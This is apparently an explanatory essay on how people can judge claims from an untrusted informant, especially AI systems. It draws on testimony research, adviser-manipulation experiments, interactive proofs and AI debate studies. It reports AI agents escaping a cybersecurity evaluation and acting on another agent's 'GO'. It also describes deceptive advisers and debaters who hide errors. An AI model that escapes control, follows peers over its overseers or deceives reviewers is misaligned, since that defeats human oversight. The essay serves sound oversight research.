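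A judge should therefore be wary of exact figures from an informant with an interest in the answer, even though children and adults tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge. Training on approval can lead an AI system to seek approval for its repair whether or not the repair works. In that case, the judge has no more reason to trust its claim that the repair works than to trust the print dealer's word.

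A judge can learn more from an informant who has evidence that the judge can check. In 1981 Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose an inspector certifies the grade of each used car, from 1 to 10, and the seller decides whether to show the certificate. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that any car without a certificate is a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 has a reason to show hers too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until buyers can assume that a car without a certificate is a 1. Buyers therefore learn the grade of every car, even though the sellers' interests are opposed to theirs.

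The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. If there is an even chance that an inspector never graded the car, a seller with a bad grade can pretend not to have one. In the example, sellers with grades of 5 and above would show their certificates, and those with lower grades would hide theirs. Buyers would value a car without a certificate at about 4.6, the average of the ungraded cars and the bad ones. The reviewer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which tests the AI system must run and counting any missing result as a failure.

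A judge must also notice when an informant leaves something out. Atlas of Science's *Stanford scholars analyze children's ability to detect sins of omission* describes an experiment by Hyowon Gweon in which two puppets each taught Elmo one function of a toy. One toy had only that function, and the other had three more. Six- and seven-year-olds gave a lower rating to the puppet that left out three functions. Four- and five-year-olds' ratings depended on which puppet they saw first. A judge who did not know about the second toy's other functions would have had no reason to rate its teacher lower.

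A judge who knows an informant's motive can partly infer what the informant left out. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but does not mention that most did not. An investigator who wanted to promote the drug would have said so if most patients had improved, so a listener who knows about the funding can infer from the word "some" that the results were probably poor. In the paper's Bayesian model, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to mislead, while listeners who allow for bias draw more accurate conclusions.

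### Whether language models discount bad advice

AI systems are increasingly in the judge's position themselves, because they act on web pages, messages and suggestions from other AI systems. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) begins with an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to the company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code.

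Robinson and colleagues summarise work from 2025 in which Wu and colleagues tested whether language models take account of a speaker's incentives. The models did this very well in controlled settings, but less well with realistic material such as online advertisements.

Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models, though not the newest, on 24 tasks. In four, the model had to search copies of real websites, some of which led to viruses, for a safe download of a pirated video game. In ten, it had to choose the best of several online listings and avoid a real scam. In the other ten, it had to choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. A second AI system, GPT-5, advised the model. It always had the right answer, along with secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

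Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. A helpful adviser raised this to 91%, and a malicious one lowered it to about 31%. Doing well without advice did not reliably protect a model from a malicious adviser. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 75 percentage points on the websites but by only 10 on the code.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad when asked. They rated recommended actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), and the average was −0.47 for actions from malicious advisers and 0.54 for those from helpful advisers. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser instead. The seven-year-olds who only recognised the puppet's trick afterwards made a similar mistake.

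The researchers tried two remedies. The simpler one warned the model that advice could be helpful or manipulative and told it to follow only advice it believed was correct. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's words away from the part of the system that chooses what to do. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without access to the advice, and a third gets the action the model would choose on its own. A formula then compares the model's own ability with a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the models' scores without an adviser, calculated by adding the effects Robinson and colleagues report.

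| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The warning had almost no effect on the code tasks. The harness removed most of the damage from malicious advice, but also most of the benefit of good advice, because in effect it mostly made the models ignore their advisers. Its formula helps to explain why. If the estimate of the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5, one recommendation with a positive rating *v* raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4. A model that solves 70% of tasks alone will then follow the adviser over its own choice only if *v* is above about 0.89, and the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54. The shopping and code tasks involved only one decision each, so the adviser had no chance to earn more trust.

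A judge who can solve most of the tasks alone loses little by ignoring an adviser. A reviewer who could not have written the repair himself has no answer of his own to use instead, and he may not be able to rate the AI system's proposal without relying on the system's explanation of it.

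## Questioning one expert and checking parts of its argument

A judge who cannot follow an expert's whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, divides the statements in experts' arguments into *esoteric* ones, whose truth a novice cannot assess, and *exoteric* ones, whose truth he may be able to find out. A novice may not understand an esoteric statement, or may understand it but be unable to verify it. Suppose an AI system tells the software reviewer that its repair is safe because a certain function never receives an empty list. He knows what that means but not whether it is true. If the system adds that only two places in the program use the function, he can check that by searching the program.

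A novice has *direct* grounds for believing an argument's conclusion if he is justified in believing its premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. Goldman expects this to be difficult for novices, because many of the premises are esoteric and novices are badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But the way an expert argues can provide *indirect* grounds. If one expert offers a rebuttal to everything her rival says and the rival never manages one, her greater expertise would explain the difference. The novice can then infer that she is more likely to be right, without knowing whether any of her rebuttals is sound. Goldman treats a quick, smooth reply as a much weaker sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give one too.

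Goldman's indirect grounds come from comparing two rival experts. A judge with only one expert has to raise the objections himself, and a novice's objections are much easier to answer than another expert's. A language model can also reply fluently to almost any objection, whether or not the model is right. A judge who questions a single AI system therefore depends mostly on the parts of its argument that he can check.

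### Good explanations and good examples

Children begin to judge explanations early. A *circular* explanation only repeats what it is supposed to explain, as in "it rains because water falls from the sky". In Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), *Why Does Rain Fall?*, five-year-olds preferred non-circular explanations, while three-year-olds did so only when the explanations were short. The quality of an informant's explanations also affected how credible the children later considered her.

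Children judge voice assistants, like teachers, partly by whether their explanations are circular. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026) reports that more children sided with a voice assistant than with a teacher on most of five science questions, but that children supported both informants more when their explanations were not circular.

Judging examples seems to be harder. A mouse, a whale and a bat are better evidence that all mammals have a certain organ than three breeds of dog are. In *More than true*, younger children remembered which informant had given which examples but did not clearly prefer the one whose examples were stronger. Older children rated informants with stronger examples as more trustworthy, but when choosing an informant, they reliably favoured only the one with diverse examples. Children over six are also more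 likely than four- and five-year-olds to look for further information after hearing a surprising claim, according to SRCD's *Older children more likely to effectively test surprising claims made by adults*.

An adult who doesn't know why it rains may only be able to give a circular explanation. But a language model can write a detailed, non-circular explanation for either answer to a question, so the judge learns much less from a model's explanation than from a person's.

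### Questioning a model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. The paper used an approach called *sandwiching*, in which the model does better at the task than the judges but worse than experts. Researchers can then use the experts' answers to check how well the judges did.

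In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. In the other, they had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words. They could ask the model, which is now several generations old, anything they liked.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
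| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants found it useful to ask for separate facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. They also started a new conversation for each possible answer and asked the model whether that answer was true or false, which could reveal inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

The table covers only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for doing better than the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Even so, they were overconfident. When their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories.

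In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found reason to doubt that questioning explained the gain on exam questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning did harm. But the pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest.

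A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. A judge who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 57% right, as the unassisted participants did. The model also got 57% when asked to answer without reasoning. If the judge uses the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model does as well on those questions as on the others, she will get between 75% and 76% right. That matches the assisted participants' score, although she has not evaluated anything the model told her. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the judge knows.

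This strategy cannot explain the gain on the story questions, since nobody knew the stories beforehand. But participants could check the model's quotations against the text.

### When the judge has no knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on subjects most people know very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes both in full.

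In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

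Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments.

When the model was wrong, participants who had read both sides' arguments were right more often than those who had not. This is promising, but the comparison was unplanned and needs confirming. In general, participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Their final probabilities had worse Brier scores, probably because confidence in this model was justified three times out of four.

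Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they failed to reach it in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected by questioning the model.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20, the model had supported the right answer. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. The other 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one case of outside help. A competent liar or a consistently mistaken model would not contradict itself in this way.

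### Research that confirms the wrong answer

The second experiment gave people more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

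The participants with research questions got 73% right and the others 74%. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also got 73%. Two of these ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, though another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant still found a legal question too hard to work out and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was right more often than not.

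Failing to find a contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of discovering that an answer is wrong when it is, and never rejects a right one. If he finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, which should raise his confidence from 75% to only about 79%. If he finds an error, his confidence should fall to zero. Across many wrong answers, his confidence should therefore fall on average. The participants became more confident, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing wrong. However, there were only 12 wrong answers, and online information about some of them may have been misleading.

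Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% even for the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants in the first of two waves did slightly worse with the research questions than without them. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and changed the instructions.

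Recchia and colleagues stress that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested, with lay judges and difficult questions. The models were also much weaker than current ones. Still, both experiments show that a judge may gain little from asking questions if he can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

### Checks that do not depend on trust

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak judge can verify the claims of a powerful and possibly dishonest informant. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier asks unpredictable questions whose answers it can check, designed so that even the cleverest prover will probably fail to defend a false claim. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake in checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts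 the theory to a person who sometimes makes mistakes and can carry out only a limited number of checks.

Their main example is an organiser whose AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser proceeds as follows:

1. She fixes the schedule and the records of when speakers and rooms are available. Before talking to the system, she lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap.
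2. She picks a requirement at random and asks the system for the records that bear on it.
3. She compares those records with the originals and checks the requirement. If it fails, she rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, she adds to her evidence and picks again. She accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*r*, where *r* is the highest probability that a false claim would pass:

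*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the organiser checks correctly, and *c* is the lowest probability that she checks correctly. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, she sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20.

The threshold works because a false claim cannot increase the evidence on average. The evidence starts at 1, and if the claim is false, it grows by a factor of 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value never rises above 1. Because the evidence also never goes below zero, it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however the AI system changes its answers during the review, so the organiser doesn't have to assume the system is honest.

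A true claim can also fail a check, because the system may cite the wrong record or the organiser may misread the right one. If each time the system answers adequately with probability *a* and the organiser checks correctly with probability *c*, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule but increase the risk of rejecting a good one.

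### How many checks it takes

Suppose there are 20 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the organiser never makes a mistake. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the conflict. The chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 59 checks. Random checking takes this many because it can pick the same requirement again. She should instead go through the whole list, which takes only 20 checks.

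Random checks work much better when errors are common. If a tenth of the entries in a long list are wrong, the chance that n random checks miss every error is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 checks. The number of checks needed is the same whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. Sampling can therefore show that errors are not common in a large piece of work, but it is unlikely to find a single isolated error.

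The organiser's own mistakes make long reviews difficult. Even if the system always answers adequately, she must make no more than one mistake per thousand checks for a conflict-free schedule to have about a 94% chance of passing 59 checks. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time. She would need 332 passed checks to reach the threshold, and the guaranteed minimum probability of a good schedule passing them all is close to zero.

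The judge might prefer to check whatever looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this if she also makes random checks with a fixed probability. Only the random checks can support the guarantee, because the other checks have no known chance of exposing an error. If she makes a random check in one round out of five on average, she needs 1,663 passes.

Some claims allow much more revealing checks. Suppose an AI system has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication by using a test Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. She multiplies both the original matrices and the system's answer by the same random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. If even one entry in the answer is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. Five tests, carried out correctly, reduce the chance of missing an error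 to at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Each test combines entries from across the whole answer, whereas a check on one requirement gives no information about the others.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests could be safer than one full recalculation, because a person is more likely to slip during a long task. The result depends on their assumptions about how often people make mistakes. When they halve the assumed mental load of the full recalculation, the recalculation becomes safe enough too. Nobody has yet tested the procedure with human checkers.

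In their simulations, one AI system questioned another, but the questioner used its own judgement instead of checks with a known chance of exposing errors. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a revision, and 15% of its wrong ones, which gives acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. An interactive proof is meant to prevent this by making the chance that a false claim passes depend on the checks and not on how convincing the prover is.

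The software reviewer would struggle to design such checks for a repair. He can run the program on random inputs, but he would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that appears on one input in a million. An AI system could make a flaw even rarer to hide it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof can cover every possible input, but one wrong step may invalidate it. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who reads 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding the error.

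A *proof assistant*, such as the program Lean, checks every step. The prover writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Here *q* is zero, and the program raises *c* almost to 1. The judge has to trust the program, its rules and assumptions, and the computer that runs it, but he doesn't have to understand the proof or know anything about the prover's record, confidence or motives.

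If an AI system proves in this way that a repaired program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, the reviewer can rely on that result without following the proof. But he must notice that it does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error.

Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a formal object does not show that it matches the original claim in ordinary language, so the judge still has to decide whether it does. Suppose someone wants proof that a program sorts lists and writes the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

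The AI system told the reviewer that its repair closes the security hole and breaks nothing else. He may be able to state the first part formally, but the second requires a description of everything the program is supposed to do. If he lets the system write that description, the system may leave out whatever it cannot prove. He can write the description himself, or test the system's version on programs he knows are faulty. If the description allows one of them, it is missing a requirement.

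## Having two AI experts argue before a human judge

A reviewer who questions one AI system has to think of the objections himself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving that job to a second AI system, which knows as much as the first and gains by exposing its mistakes.

The game they proposed has simple rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
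2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.

The reward is *zero-sum*, meaning whatever one system wins, the other loses. A system therefore gains as much from exposing a flaw in its opponent's case as from making a good case of its own.

The debates are meant for training. Over many rounds each system learns what wins, and afterwards people can use its opening answers without holding a debate. Nobody assigns a system a false answer to defend, and both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that both will learn to give true answers, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while an opponent needs to find only one flaw. They call this premise an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges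 but not others.

### Narrowing the dispute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the software reviewer's problem. One AI system writes a large change to a program. A second claims that one of the functions returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The reviewer can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

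The judge's check also gives him evidence about the steps that nobody disputed, because if the second system had found a worse flaw, it would have done better to attack that one. When its best objection fails, the judge has more reason to trust the rest of the program, provided the system was able to find any flaws there.

Irving and colleagues make the same point with arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, which is one too many. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and these two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check 20 additions and test whether one number is prime, instead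 of testing a million.

In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time can check a single expert's solution to any problem in the class NP, because those solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since real debaters will miss things and human judges are not algorithms.

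A judge can also spoil a debate by deciding too soon. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, but Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each statement, but should decide only when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the verdict.

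### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob wins the argument about primes only if he knows which half Alice got wrong. The theory assumes that he does, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trying out debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and this seemed possible for every physics question they had been studying. They call these *obfuscated arguments*. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is true. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the true argument, and almost certainly all right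 in the false one too.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, illustrates the problem. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, because it has none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, but she can't say which half of the claim is false without knowing roughly how large the factors are, and finding that out could require factoring the number.

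Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which moves the burden of locating the error from Bob to Alice. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could say that each half of the false claim has a 50% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't show that he is wrong about either half.

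Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob, with computing effort comparable to Alice's, can win on average against a false argument. An honest Alice can also win with a true argument, but only if it is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a true argument holds only if all 100 of its independent steps hold. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of holding. If he gives each step a 99% chance, that drops to about 37%. The two estimates for each step differ by less than a percentage point, so Alice gains little by disputing any one step, and she loses the debate even though her argument is true.

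The procedure therefore rejects some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. To convince the reviewer, an AI system would have to support its repair with enough separate tests that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better when they saw both arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues,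 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still scored about the same with the arguments as without them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions from the same collection. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of around 5,000 words. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single expert defended an answer that was wrong half the time. The difference has a *p-value* of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

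The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun, and the mix of debaters changed over that period. But the judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

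*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises how Michael and colleagues explain why their results differed from the earlier failures. Their judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. They also couldn't read the story at all, whereas Parrish's judges could read it briefly.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges could usually tell when GPT-4 was defending a wrong answer, so an opponent was of little use. They were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with 60% when a person defended the wrong answer.

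AI debaters soon became more useful. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judge. They used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and used another query to pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy. Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Excluding verdicts held with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right.

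Khan and colleagues also tested the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, this time with an AI model as the judge. As they made the debaters more persuasive, the one arguing for the right answer gained more than its opponent, and the judge's accuracy rose. But accuracy fell when they made a lone consultant more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness seems to help the judge find the truth only if someone equally persuasive is arguing for it.

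The hidden text makes these results hard to apply to the reviewer's problem. A judge who can't see a story can still understand any sentence a debater quotes from it, and the liar can't forge a quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. The reviewer can already read every line of his program, but he can't see what the lines do together, and quoting them won't show him. Irving and colleagues had suggested such experiments as a substitute, using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. Debate may work in these experiments and still fail when the debaters think better than the judge.

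The stories were also invented, so judges had no opinions about them beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People judging real-world claims often start out believing one side.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected judges with strong opinions about COVID-19 from 650 candidates. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as how well home-made masks work. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played every AI role, and the researchers gave it reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate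 sessions and 448 consultant sessions. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after these sessions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points each. Consultancy misled the mainstream judges but not the sceptics. In 22.9% of their consultancies, mainstream judges gave up a right answer for a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of their debates. This explains the result that Rahman and colleagues emphasise, that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points, p < 0.01) than for sceptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2).

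In the consultancy sessions, a judge's change of mind was weak evidence that the new answer was right. When the consultant argued against the judge's answer, the judge abandoned it in 75% of sessions if it was wrong and 51% if it was right. A change of mind therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of the new answer.

Judges were overconfident after both procedures, though less so after debate. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always said 70% would have scored 0.21, better than the judges did after debate. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions are weaker evidence than 448 sessions with different judges would be.

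The largest recent study avoids that last problem by giving each person a single debate or consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited about 690 people and kept the answers of 507 after exclusions. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, black holes and the 3D printing of organs. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, a true one and a false one written to fit the false general statement. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioning one copy as a consultant, they chose again.

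The table shows accuracy before and after this stage for five groups. It leaves out the discussion of the question that some groups had afterwards. Running many tests will produce some low p-values by chance, so the researchers adjusted theirs upwards to account for the number of tests.

| Group | Judges | Before | After | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
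| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The main result is that the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure is below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers wanted about half of the judges to hold the false general belief. The 45 who held it were right only 20% of the time at first, while the other 47 were right 62% of the time. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The final figure is not clearly better than guessing, since a person tossing a coin 92 times would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

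The individual changes of mind are more convincing. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges were right, and only four of them switched to the wrong answer. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 switched to the right one. Judges who were guessing would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones. That is roughly what happened in consultancy, where 18 of the 41 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, as did 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong one. The consultancy judges' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, although they were no more accurate.

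Three of the groups in the table read a debate and then answered the same question again. The group with the significant result started with the lowest accuracy and gained the most. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points from that one group. It also has stronger statistical support, because 324 people guessing by coin toss would reach 59% only about 0.1% of the time.

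The comparison with consultancy is less secure than the corrected p-values suggest. The consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group, so it had less room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with groups of 80 and 92 people. Rahman's study had more sessions and more evenly matched starting points, so it is better evidence that debate beats consultancy. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

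The remaining debate group answered a question about a different claim within the same subject. For example, a judge who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. If the debate had corrected her general belief, she should do better on such questions too. The group's final accuracy was close to that of the main debate group but not significantly above chance, so it is uncertain whether the benefit extends to other claims in the same subject.

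As in Khan's study, judges were more often right when they felt sure. People who had read a debate on the claim they were judging were right 61% of the time. Among the 28% of them who were at least 85% confident, accuracy was 75%. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest. But one confident verdict in four would still be wrong, and confidence can rise without accuracy improving, as it did among the consultancy judges.

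Debate had mixed effects when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so debate could add little. The researchers also instructed some models to hold the false general belief, so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results may reflect the assigned role more than the arguments. In Rahman's study, AI judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs did better than the participants themselves, answering 78.5% correctly after debate.

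### Panels of judges

If one judge is often wrong after a debate, several might do better. Irving and colleagues suggested using majority votes and giving more weight to people who judge well, to counter judges' tendency to believe what they want to hear.

After collecting participants' answers, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases have a corrected p-value of 0.028.

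Weighting judges' votes by confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, the highest that human judges reached in the study. That is 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, and a difference of two groups is too small to show that the weighting helps.

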